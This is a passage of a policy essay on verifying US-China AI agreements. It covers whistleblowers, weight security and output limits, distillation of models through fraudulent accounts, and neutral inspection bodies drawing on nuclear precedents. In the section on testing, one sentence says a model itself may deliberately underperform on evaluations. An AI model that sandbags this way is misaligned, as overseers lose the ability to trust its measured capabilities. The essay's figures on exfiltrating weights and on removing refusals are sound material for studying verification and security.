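Monitoring makes this harder. The government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce advises security teams to watch for "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior", because some insider crimes follow them. An engineer who argues with managers about an illegal training run could easily fit that description. The draft allows a lab to suspend the access of someone it considers a risk, which is sensible if the person is a spy but also makes it easy to punish a critic. Whistleblowers have already made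 a similar complaint about OpenAI, telling the US financial regulator in 2024 that its agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to the authorities.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who could report anything. If each of n people who know about a violation independently has a chance p of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it, a secret shared by 287 people, the number of contributors to GPT-4, has about a 94% chance of coming out. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 18%. The real chances may be lower, since a government planning to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them. It would also need fewer people as AI systems take over more research. Baker and colleagues consider training those systems to report violations themselves, but concede that people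 could remove the behavior.

Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft deals with many of these problems on paper. It cancels contract terms that forbid protected reports, bans retaliation by employers and governments, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Nuclear safeguards include no such explicit protections. The draft does not offer to pay informants, because states might see that as paying their citizens to betray them.

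Article X also appears to contradict itself. It lets the treaty's technical body reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives. Read literally, the second rule would let the US government learn which American engineer had reported an American lab. The treaty would need to exempt whistleblowers' identities from that rule.

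To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that the lab regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so nobody outside can tell who had something to report. Meeting in person matters because the employer or the state may control employees' computers. Interviewing all 400 staff at the compute site for half an hour twice a year would take 400 hours, which a small team could manage.

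During a visit, an employee could use a supervised computer to check the lab's declarations about their own work. Neither the lab's representative nor the verifier's could see the screen. An employee who doesn't know about the violation might still notice that a declared project doesn't match the work they did. The parties would also agree that a report may include a description of the violation and where to look for evidence, but not copies of the weights, data or code.

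Such an office would attract spies, who could photograph everyone going in or set up a fake reporting channel to recruit unhappy staff. A fixed address and interviewers approved by both governments would make a fake channel easier to recognize. The lab could then keep its rule on foreign contacts, with an exception only for that office.

### Five ways to handle names

The parties could combine several of the arrangements below. In the third, a neutral body would keep the list that links numbers to names. A neutral body is an organization that reports conclusions to the parties without passing on the underlying data.

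| Arrangement | What the verifier learns | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No names | Nothing about staff from the declaration | Nothing |
| Role counts | How many people do each job, and whether that number is plausible | The size of each team |
| Numbers in place of names | Who has which job, when they join or leave, and whom to call for interview | Little, unless a job description identifies someone or the list leaks |
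| Names on request for a stated cause | Who was responsible for a particular event | A few names each time |
| Reporting channel without a list | Whatever insiders choose to report | Possibly the faces of visitors, and whatever they say |

Withholding all names would leave inspectors with no way to choose whom to interview, though it looks like the safest option. Disclosing the number of staff in each role would add very little risk. Inspectors could then notice, for example, if a site with 100,000 chips claimed to have only three network engineers, but they still couldn't tell whether they were meeting real engineers or actors.

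If staff were listed by number instead of name, inspectors could select operator 27 and meet the same person again next year. But if the entry says that number 27 has led model training since March 2024, anyone who reads the lab's papers can work out who that is, so job descriptions should stay broad. An interviewer would also see the person's face, which software can match to a photograph online. Seating the person behind a screen would help, or the neutral body's own staff could conduct the interview.

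Letting inspectors request names for a stated cause works well for questions such as who was on duty during three days of unexplained power use. Each answer does little harm, but repeated requests could identify most of the staff. If every request reveals six of the 40 operators at random, ten requests will reveal about 32 of them. The agreement would need a yearly limit on requests, and inspectors would have to return or destroy the names once they had settled the question.

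An agreement that limits chips or training runs should normally rely on role counts, the reporting office, and interviews in which the staff who run the cluster are identified by number. The lab would disclose names only when something specific needed explaining. Custodians' names should be the hardest to obtain, because cluster operators and researchers can answer most questions about how the lab used its chips. A treaty that restricted research would need a register of researchers by name, but the register could leave out their home addresses, relatives and access to weights.

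## What a verifier needs to know about weights and what a thief needs

Custodians' names are sensitive only because custodians can copy the weights, which are what thieves want most. A verifier can answer most treaty questions about a model with a few lines of text, while a thief needs a large part of a very large file. Inspection is therefore easier to reconcile with protecting the weights than their appeal to thieves suggests.

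### Five questions about a model

An agreement that limits how labs train or use models raises five questions about each model. The table lists the minimum information needed to answer each question, with a rough estimate of its size.

| Treaty question | Least information that answers it | Size | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model exist? | A register entry with a number, a date and a fingerprint of the weights | 100 bytes | The lab may have left other models out |
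| Did its training stay within the limit? | The number of operations, and a yes or no from repeating parts of the training | 100 bytes | The lab may have hidden some of the training |
| How many copies are there? | A count for each declared site | A few bytes per site | There may be copies elsewhere |
| Is the model in use the one that inspectors tested? | Whether two fingerprints match | 1 bit | The lab may have fingerprinted a different file |
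| Has anyone changed it? | Whether the fingerprint is the same as last time, and if not, a short account of the change | Up to a few hundred bytes | The account may be false |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a formula calculates from a file of any length. One common formula, SHA-256, always gives 32 bytes, so a terabyte of weights is about 31 billion times larger than its fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file with the same one.

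Fingerprints are most useful for the fourth question. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest comparing the fingerprint of a model's weights and software during a test with the fingerprint of what the lab runs afterwards. *Summary*, a 2026 digest of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this could catch a lab that submits a weaker model for testing. The comparison is worthless if the lab can fingerprint one file and run another, so a protected part of the chip would have to compute the fingerprint. Without such chips, inspectors could repeat some tests on the version customers use and compare the results, but that doesn't work for an unreleased model.

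A fingerprint mismatch often has an innocent cause. Scher and Thiergart note that developers commonly modify a model between outside testing and release, and even compressing it to save money changes the fingerprint. They therefore suggest keeping a tamper-resistant record of changes, which could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another. The verifier might then ask for new tests only after a large change. However, the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate its importance, since a little extra training can remove a model's refusals.

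The question about training is harder because the finished weights do not show how many operations went into them. The lab has to declare a number, and the verifier can have a data center that both sides trust repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and check that the results match. The verifier learns only whether they match, but the data center's machines have to hold the weights, so the lab still risks having them stolen. Even an honestly declared number can differ from the number of operations performed, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a training run declared at 10^25 operations used 1.5 × 10^25. A treaty would have to specify which number to use.

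A verifier looking for secret models gains nothing from a copy of the declared weights, because no information about those weights can show that a lab has no undeclared models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies watch for economic or military effects that the declared models could not have produced. They concede that two of the most important uses of secret models, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to notice. Whether a lab can account for all its chips' working time is better evidence.

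### What a thief needs

Besides the weights, RAND lists only two things that someone needs to run a stolen model, computing power and the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about 750 words of output. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights file. The weights are the only bulky item of the three, which gives the lab a chance to stop them from leaving.

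A thief may not need the whole file. RAND doubts that 1% of the weights would be very useful but warns that 25% might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It advises labs to assume that the useful part is a tenth of the file's size or less. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that the useful part could be 16 to 100 times smaller than the file.

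RAND's answer is to limit how much data can leave. In one of its examples, approved researchers may run any code they like on the weights, but the server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour:

400 KB × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 GB a year

(RAND describes this as about 100 bits a second, but it is closer to 890.) In another example, up to 50 researchers may each take out one gigabyte a month. RAND suggests that at SL4, the total data leaving the protected machines in a year should be no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. The table shows how long a thief using the entire allowance would need to take out a one-terabyte file.

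| Output limit | Whole file | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 28.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 50 users with 1 GB a month each | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |

The first limit still gives fairly good protection even if Brown and colleagues are right, because few secrets in AI are worth waiting three years for. The third gives weak protection unless the lab also notices that 50 accounts are using their full quota every month. RAND recommends such monitoring and says more research is needed to set the limits properly.

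At SL5, RAND would let a completely isolated network release up to 50 GB a month in total, which for a one-terabyte model is 12 times the SL4 allowance. Unlike at SL4, several people have to review and approve everything that leaves, so the protection depends on the reviewers as well as the limit.

All of these limits work only for large models. Thiergart and colleagues say their hardware cap assumes the weights are much larger than the results that must leave the enclave. If a small model had dangerous abilities, a lab would need other defenses.

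### A reporting channel for the verifier

The same arithmetic shows how much data a lab could safely let a verifier send home. Suppose the hypothetical compute site has 200 registered models and versions, and a daily report gives 200 bytes about each, or 40 KB in total. The report also gives an hourly power reading for each of the site's roughly 1,670 racks, at two bytes per reading, which adds 80 KB. If hardware capped the channel at 120 KB a day, sending a terabyte would take about 23,000 years, and sending a hundredth of a terabyte would take about 230.

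A single camera's connection, carrying live video at one megabit a second, enough for a modest picture, could carry a terabyte in about three months. A lab would therefore have good reason to refuse a live camera but little reason to refuse a daily text report. Recordings from a network tap are far larger still and would have to stay on site.

The report should count toward the site's total allowance, because RAND's SL4 limit applies to all connections together. Otherwise each new treaty channel would raise the limit a little.

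Even a tiny channel can leak an encryption key. A key of the strength RAND recommends is 32 bytes long, the same as a fingerprint, and a thief who already had an encrypted drive would need only the key. The host can reduce this risk by allowing only fixed fields whose contents it can check. It can recalculate a fingerprint to confirm that the field contains nothing else, but it cannot check a "comments" box this way. Power readings should also be rounded to limit what they could leak.

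Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs process results inside the enclave and send out only totals or the necessary extracts. Inspectors could do the same with their tests. Pass-or-fail results for 10,000 test questions fit into 1,250 bytes.

### Know-how that fits in a visitor's memory

A cap on outgoing data does not protect ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to RAND's report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine how labs could protect the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They consulted 20 experts, mainly in security, and concluded that such insights have no natural "size defense". Their example is the attention mechanism, the idea behind most current language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call or party conversation.

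Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, researchers can work freely with the weights in an isolated room, on the assumption that people can carry very little out in their memory or on paper. That assumption holds for a terabyte of numbers, but not for a better way to train a model, which an inspector might pick up from a few lines of code or a diagram on a whiteboard.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model right away, while stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Using that know-how takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang has none of these, but the United States and China have all of them, so an inspector from a rival power is among the people a lab has most reason to keep away from its methods.

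A verifier has one legitimate reason to ask about training methods, which is to learn how quickly they are improving. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a training limit of 10^25 operations would, after two years, allow models that would have taken 8 × 10^25 operations when the treaty began. The parties would need to lower the limit from time to time to keep up with these improvements.

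The least a lab could disclose to answer this question is a ratio, for example that last year's methods would have needed three times as many operations. A competitor would find the ratio interesting but could not use it to train anything. The ratio is hard to check without seeing the methods, and a lab that wanted a higher limit would have a reason to understate it. Inspectors could check it roughly against published research and the performance of models whose training they had already verified.

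For the other treaty questions, inspectors can mostly avoid learning about a lab's methods. They can ask how many operations a run used without asking why the lab designed it that way. Software can compare logs with declarations so that nobody has to read the training code. If someone does have to read it, the risk of exposing the lab's methods is hard to remove, because an inspector who understands the code well enough to check it can also learn from it.

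This risk adds to one that labs already face. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers of every class could obtain insights through people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences. A lab whose researchers talk with competitors every week has a weak case for excluding an inspector who visits four times a year. A lab that met the report's highest security level, which includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and on-site housing, would have a stronger case.

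### Testing a model without letting anyone imitate it

A model's outputs are also worth protecting, because a competitor can use them for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues list them among the assets an SL5 lab must guard for this reason. Brown and colleagues observe that the resulting imitations usually perform much worse than the original, but they can still save a competitor a lot of work.

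On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens (pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, described the campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They objected to the campaigns rather than to distillation itself, a legitimate technique that labs also use on their own models.

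Two earlier disclosures indicate how many queries can be involved. In February 2026, Anthropic revealed that three of these companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Lawfare mentions a smaller case in which Google counted 100,000 queries to Gemini. Neither figure measures how good the resulting imitations were.

If an average answer takes up 4 KB, 16 million answers come to 64 GB, which would take 18 years to send out at RAND's limit of 400 KB an hour. But 100,000 answers come to only 400 MB, which could get out in six weeks. An output limit that protects the weights well may therefore do little to stop someone from taking the answers to a small, well-chosen set of questions.

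A treaty test could easily have 10,000 questions, a tenth of the number in the Gemini case. The safest arrangement would be to keep the full answers in the building, where inspectors could read them on a screen, and let only the scores leave. The parties could also cap the number of questions per year. The verifier would need to keep the questions secret, because a lab that knew them in advance could train the model to pass.

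Simple questions may not be enough to test a model. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer, or the model itself, may deliberately perform badly, and that good testers may need to train the model further or examine its internal workings. This brings the testers much closer to the weights. Scher and Thiergart would hold these tests in a data center that both sides trust. A lab could reasonably demand that testers use only the site's computers and take out only an agreed form.

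The risk that treaty testing helps a rival imitate a model depends on whether the public can use that model. If the model has been released, a foreign company can collect its answers through ordinary accounts, even 24,000 of them, so a few thousand treaty questions add almost nothing. If it hasn't been released, the test may be a rival's only chance to see its answers.

### Keeping the weights in a few monitored places

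A verifier would still need to know about every copy of a model, including any the lab has not declared, to check some treaty rules. The parties might, for example, forbid using a certain model to design weapons, or require every running copy to have a safety filter. According to Scher and Thiergart, verifying such a rule requires knowing where all the copies are running and confirming that each one follows it.

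Scher and Thiergart think the most promising solution is to keep the weights in a small number of monitored data centers, with security good enough to prevent any copy from leaving. They estimate it would take one to five years to develop. Their alternatives look harder. Labs could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, but those chips might not withstand a determined state. Labs could also run a small, essential part of each model in one central place, an idea Scher and Thiergart call speculative. Governments could restrict almost every AI chip in the world. MIRI also describes monitoring every copy as difficult but possibly achievable if labs can protect the weights in a few data centers.

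If they are right, verification depends on strong security, though security may also obstruct it. A stolen copy would run where no inspector could watch it, perhaps in a country that never joined the agreement. A government could also stage a theft to supply an ally or its own secret site. A treaty might therefore require each party to protect its weights to an agreed standard and report any theft, much as nuclear agreements require states to guard their material and report certain breaches.

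Several security measures already produce the evidence a verifier would want. If a lab needs several people to approve each new copy, as RAND recommends, the record of approvals is also a list of copies. The limit on outgoing data makes it as hard for the lab to secretly send the model to another site as for a thief to steal it. Inspectors could measure the capacity of the outgoing cables without going near the weights. The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to fit within one facility, so inspectors would have a definite place to watch.

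A lab's defenses are meant to stop outsiders and disloyal employees, but a verifier also has to consider that the lab's managers or their government might cheat, as at a nuclear plant. Everyone who approves copies of the weights works for the lab, and a government could tell them all to sign. Scher and Thiergart accordingly say that the security must hold against both the developer and the country operating the data center, and suggest that countries work together on it.

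The verifier would need some control over the ways out of the enclave. The two sides could jointly seal the device that limits outgoing data, and an inspector could be present when drives with a new copy leave the building. The verifier could also see the results of certain security tests. At SL4, for example, RAND recommends running software inside the protected area that constantly tries to contact the internet, and the verifier needs to know only whether it has ever connected. The lab's security chief would dislike having to explain how the outer boundary works, but the lab could keep the cameras, alarms and layout inside to itself.

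For SL5, RAND proposed in 2024 that any disc or drive leaving an isolated network hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, except when the lab is moving the weights themselves. If the useful part of a model can be 100 times smaller than the weights file, one such disc might be enough for either a thief or a cheating government, so the limit would need to be stricter.

Keeping weights in a few places suits some models better than others. A lab that uses a model only for its own research can keep it in one or two enclaves. A popular commercial model may have to run in dozens of data centers to serve its customers, and each center would need the same protection and monitoring. If a lab has published a model's weights, anybody may have a copy, so a verifier can't count the copies. Keeping weights in a few places also makes sabotage more attractive, because destroying two buildings might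 destroy every copy.

The arrangement also cannot rule out that a lab hid a copy of an older model before inspections began. It would work best for models that begin training in a monitored data center after the agreement takes effect, since inspectors could then track the weights from the start.

The idea has less independent support than the number of documents suggests. Scher later became lead author of the draft treaty, Thiergart became lead author of the SL5 draft, and MIRI's text summarizes their joint report. Still, purely for security reasons, RAND reached a similar recommendation about storing weights in a few places.

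## Disclosure to a neutral body only

A lab might tell an impartial inspector many things that it would not tell a rival government. Under the proposal for a neutral body, an agency would check each party's declarations and give the other parties only its conclusions. The US government, for example, would learn that a Chinese site had complied with the agreement, but not who rented its data halls. The same limits would apply to what the Chinese government learned about American sites.

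At the hypothetical compute site, the agency would receive the chip counts, the names of large tenants and the power readings. Every quarter it might tell the other parties that inspectors had confirmed the declared number of chips and found no sign of a training run above the limit. If three days of power use in May did not match the declared work, the agency would first ask the lab to explain, and would tell the other parties only if the explanation was unsatisfactory.

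Confidentiality becomes hard to maintain when the agency accuses a government of cheating. The agency can report compliance without releasing evidence, but an accused government will deny the charge, and the other parties will want proof before they act. An agreement would have to settle in advance how much data the agency may release to support an accusation, and to whom.

### Who sees the data in existing agreements

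| Arrangement | Who collects the data | Who sees it | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| START treaties | Each of the two rivals | Both rivals | Each rival for itself |
| IAEA | The agency's inspectors | The agency's staff and, as far as necessary, its board | The staff, then the board |
| Nuclear test ban organization | Monitoring stations in 89 countries | Every member state | Each state for itself |
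| Euratom and ABACC | Regional inspectors, often alongside the IAEA's | The regional body and the IAEA | Both bodies, separately |

The START treaties did not use a neutral party. Under START I, according to case studies of security agreements by Wasil and colleagues, disagreements went to a joint commission of American and Russian officials, which met in confidence and decided by consensus. The US agency that trained the American inspectors also escorted the Russian inspectors around American bases.

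The IAEA keeps the information its inspectors collect confidential from other states, but states still govern it. Its board has 35 member countries, and 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. A new director general needs the votes of two-thirds of the board and the approval of the full membership. The agency cannot punish anyone, but if the board finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

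The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has not entered into force, but its organization in Vienna already runs a worldwide network that monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. Any member can have the raw data as well as the organization's analysis, and the treaty leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The data is easy to share because a seismometer records ground shaking and reveals very little about the host's laboratories. The closest AI equivalents would be satellite images and regional electricity data, which parties could pool without much risk. Server logs would be riskier to share because they could reveal more about the host's work.

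The network also depends on host countries to send data from their stations. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending data for a time, and Russia said that sending it was voluntary.

Euratom has inspected civil nuclear plants in western Europe since the late 1950s. It collects the operators' accounts and forwards them to the IAEA, and inspectors from the two bodies often work together. The Brazilian-Argentine agency, ABACC, dates from 1991, when the two countries decided to open their nuclear programs to each other. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, which is unusual for an international agency.

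Neither regional body has replaced the IAEA, which draws its own conclusions about all these plants. In 2004 the IAEA spent months arguing with Brazil over panels that hid the centrifuges at the Resende enrichment plant, even though ABACC was already inspecting there. Regional inspectors can reduce outsiders' work and ease rivalry between neighbors, but outsiders have been unwilling to rely on them alone.

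### Civilian programs and rivals' arms

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" tend to assume that inspection methods that work for power stations would also work between superpowers. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear weapons analyst Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon, criticizes AI thinkers for moving too freely between two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear program is in fact civilian. Arms control verification checks whether rival states are keeping an agreement about their weapons, and the states negotiate the procedures themselves. These can be very intrusive, as in the 1987 missile treaty, or entirely remote, as with the network that monitors for nuclear tests. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and they expect the same for AI.

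Neutral agencies such as the IAEA mostly inspect civilian programs. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles, they inspected each other. Verifying an agreement to stop smaller countries or private companies from training dangerous models would resemble the IAEA's job. If the agreement limited what the United States and China may train, the agency would be checking two rivals' most valuable strategic assets, and the mutual inspections under START would be the closer precedent.

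Chemical weapons are a partial exception. Russia and the United States both let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, into military sites to watch the destruction of their declared stockpiles. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. But both countries were getting rid of weapons they no longer wanted, while an AI lab would be showing inspectors what it most wanted to keep.

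A closer test came in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to work out how the agency could check plutonium from dismantled warheads without seeing anything classified. They made good technical progress and drafted a model agreement. The effort ended in 2002, and neither country put the arrangement into practice.

### Who might run an AI version

Daley proposes a technical secretariat that the United States and China would govern jointly. National law would oblige labs, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. The secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. Daley does not discuss staffing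 or funding.

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body answers to an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. The council appoints a director-general for four years, renewable once, and its members pay the regular budget in shares they agree among themselves. Both the inspected party and the party that requested a challenge inspection must approve the inspection team.

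This joint body would not be neutral, because it would pass everything it receives to the two leading powers. Scher and colleagues expect that both would insist on doing their own analysis anyway. The terms are poor for other countries. France, for example, would declare its data centers to two foreign governments without a matching right to see their declarations. An agreement could keep most of the structure but replace the data-sharing rule with one closer to the IAEA's.

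A body with links to the UN would have a broader membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests an International AI Agency that would harmonize countries' domestic AI rules and monitor them, which puts it on the civilian side of Panda and McKeon's line. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the scientists' views, not the UN's, describes how reporting might work. A developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company providing the chips would check that notification before granting access. The scheme would at first cover only large training runs.

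The chip provider's check is worth much less when a lab owns its data center, because the lab would be checking itself. The agency would need inspectors or devices at those sites.

If such an agency copied the IAEA, its members would pay assessed contributions, and its staff would be international civil servants who may not take instructions from any government. It would also have the IAEA's enforcement problem. The United States and China can both veto Security Council sanctions, so after a finding against either, pressure to comply would have to come from publicity and the other parties' reactions.

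A third country could offer to do the checking, or at least to host it. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, from September 2026, proposes Australia because it has no leading lab to favor and no advanced program that could benefit from a rival's secrets. Australia hosts 21 facilities of the test ban network and has a government office with long experience of nuclear and chemical verification. Its AI safety institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years but no mandate for verification. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States, and so recommends it as a contributor to a multilateral body. That concession seems right, particularly as Australia also shares intelligence with Washington.

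*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) would ask less of the host. It proposes a data center in a neutral state, controlled by that state or an international institution, where the parties could run checks on sensitive data. The center would delete the data after each check. Both sides would inspect the building and its machines, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device, in case the host or anyone else tried to seize the center. With several centers in different countries, no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut its own.

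Secret information is harder to remove from staff than from equipment, so Harack and colleagues expect that people who examine it might have to accept limits on travel. They suggest giving assessors the most sensitive work early in their time at the center, followed by low-stakes work while the limits last. They think construction could start now, but they admit that nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a building against the strongest attackers. They consider the feasibility of securing it a major open question for AI verification as a whole.

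National AI institutes could also vouch for their own labs to one another. In one version that Harack and colleagues describe, an international organization would check only whether each country had put the agreed standards into its own law, much as in civil aviation. In another, countries would send experts to review each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for money laundering rules. Each institute would keep its own labs' data and be funded by its own government. Inspected parties would like this because fewer outsiders would see anything, but verifiers would have to rely on the word of an office that works for the government they suspect.

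This version also faces a practical obstacle in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Asia Society finds that in both, the people who know how to test models often lack political authority, and the people with authority lack the expertise. An American testing center might honestly vouch for what it had seen but have no power to make a lab show it the rest. Exchanging inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil do, would make this version much more convincing, but it would bring back the problem of having a rival's officials in the building.

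### Spying on and through neutral bodies

The worst case on record is the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, which looked for banned weapons in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. It borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying them. It also ran its own eavesdropping operation because Iraqi officials kept moving things shortly before inspectors arrived. It needed foreign intelligence services to help with the recordings.

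In early 1999, American officials speaking anonymously told newspapers that US intelligence had placed agents in the inspection teams. They also said that American technicians, without telling the UN, had used UNSCOM's remote camera system to hide equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications. The US government publicly maintained that it had been helping the inspectors. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, including locating Saddam Hussein.

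The American use of UNSCOM is therefore well established, although much of the detail comes from unnamed officials. Critics also allege that the information helped pick targets for the American and British bombing of December 1998. This is plausible, because the bombs hit security organizations that inspectors had investigated. But the United States had other sources, and nobody has publicly traced a target to UNSCOM's files.

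UNSCOM never went back to Iraq. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give them none in return.

Iran's main accusation against the IAEA, that the agency gave Iranian scientists' names to their killers, remains unproven. Iran made the claim in June 2025, citing secret documents that its officials said came from a large collection Iranian spies had obtained from Israel. Published extracts supposedly showed the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, coordinating with Israel, but nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed that the extracts are genuine.

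Iran's lesser complaints have more substance. The IAEA's restricted reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours of going to member states. In 2012, hackers published contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the agency, which confirmed that someone had stolen data from an old server. The agency also uses intelligence from governments hostile to Iran, including documents that Israel took from Tehran. It has to check such tips, but Iran can say with some justification that its enemies influence what inspectors ask about.

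Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, three weeks after the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations and shortly after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A September agreement to resume inspections had collapsed by November.

In April 2018, four Russians with diplomatic passports parked a rented car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The trunk contained an antenna and other equipment for breaking into wireless networks. At the time, the OPCW was analyzing the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Dutch intelligence officers stopped the four men and put them on a plane home. In October, the Dutch government published photographs, passport details and a receipt for a taxi ride from a Russian military intelligence building to a Moscow airport.

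Russia called the trip routine, and although the United States indicted the men, no court has tried them. The physical evidence for an attempted hack is still strong. The Dutch say the attempt failed, and there is no public evidence that the men took any data. They were apparently going next to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez does analysis for the OPCW, so the country's reputation for neutrality would evidently not have protected the laboratory.

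Russia was a member of the OPCW and sat on its executive council. It could read the reports that members receive, but it also sent hackers to get information that members weren't given. Any AI agency should expect some of its own members to do the same.

### Whether a great power would accept the verdict

A government that thinks its survival is at stake may not accept a neutral body's assurance that other parties are complying. For example, on March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. He turned out to be right, but the United States had decided not to believe him and invaded less than two weeks later.

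Most cases are less extreme, and a state need not trust the agency completely to learn something from it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. An honest agency would catch 80% of cheaters and never accuse an innocent party, while a captured agency always reports compliance. Let q be the chance that the rival controls the agency. If the agency reports compliance, the remaining chance of cheating is:

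0.2 × [0.2(1 − q) + q] / (0.2 × [0.2(1 − q) + q] + 0.8)

| Chance that the rival controls the agency | Remaining suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 20% |

Because the table's numbers are invented, it shows only that the report keeps much of its value under moderate distrust. A clean report from this agency would not be enough for a government that could not accept even a 5% chance. That government would also want to use its own satellites and agents, and the proposal does not prevent this. The agency's reports would probably matter most to middle-sized countries, which have fewer satellites and agents.

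Another reply is to rely less on anyone's judgment. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that instead of demanding political trust first, scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere should build technical tools that make it less necessary. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds checks built into the chips attractive where the parties cannot agree on a trusted third party, but the estimates it gathered for such hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

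Technical proof and a neutral agency can also work together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary ways to check claims. Somebody still has to inspect the devices, investigate odd results and decide what they mean. For disputed technical questions, Daley suggests a panel that would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are but protect its methods, and admits that this fails unless both sides trust the panel.

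### Capture

Whoever pays for an agency or chooses its leaders can put pressure on it. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani said the United States was irritated by his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was moving toward war. The motive is disputed, but the members voted him out, and an international labor tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

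Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China could fire the director-general alone, because the council acts by consensus. But the same rule would let either of them block a second term, so a director-general who wanted one would have to please both. More seriously, a challenge inspection also needs consensus, so each country could veto inspections on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours.

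An AI agreement could copy that rule, limit the director-general to one term, and collect several years' funding in advance so that a member could not threaten to withhold it during an investigation. The agency should employ its own inspectors, since borrowed ones were part of the trouble in Iraq. Teams of mixed nationality would also help, because a spy would have to work beside colleagues from other countries. These measures would make capture slower and easier to notice, but an intelligence service could still recruit an inspector, who would know more about the world's AI sites than almost anyone.

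### One archive for every spy to rob

An agency that collected every party's declarations would hold the locations, tenants and usage records of the world's large AI sites. Its archive would be more attractive to thieves than any single government's files. If the agency had a 3% chance each year of losing the archive to a given rival, the chance over ten years would be about 26%.

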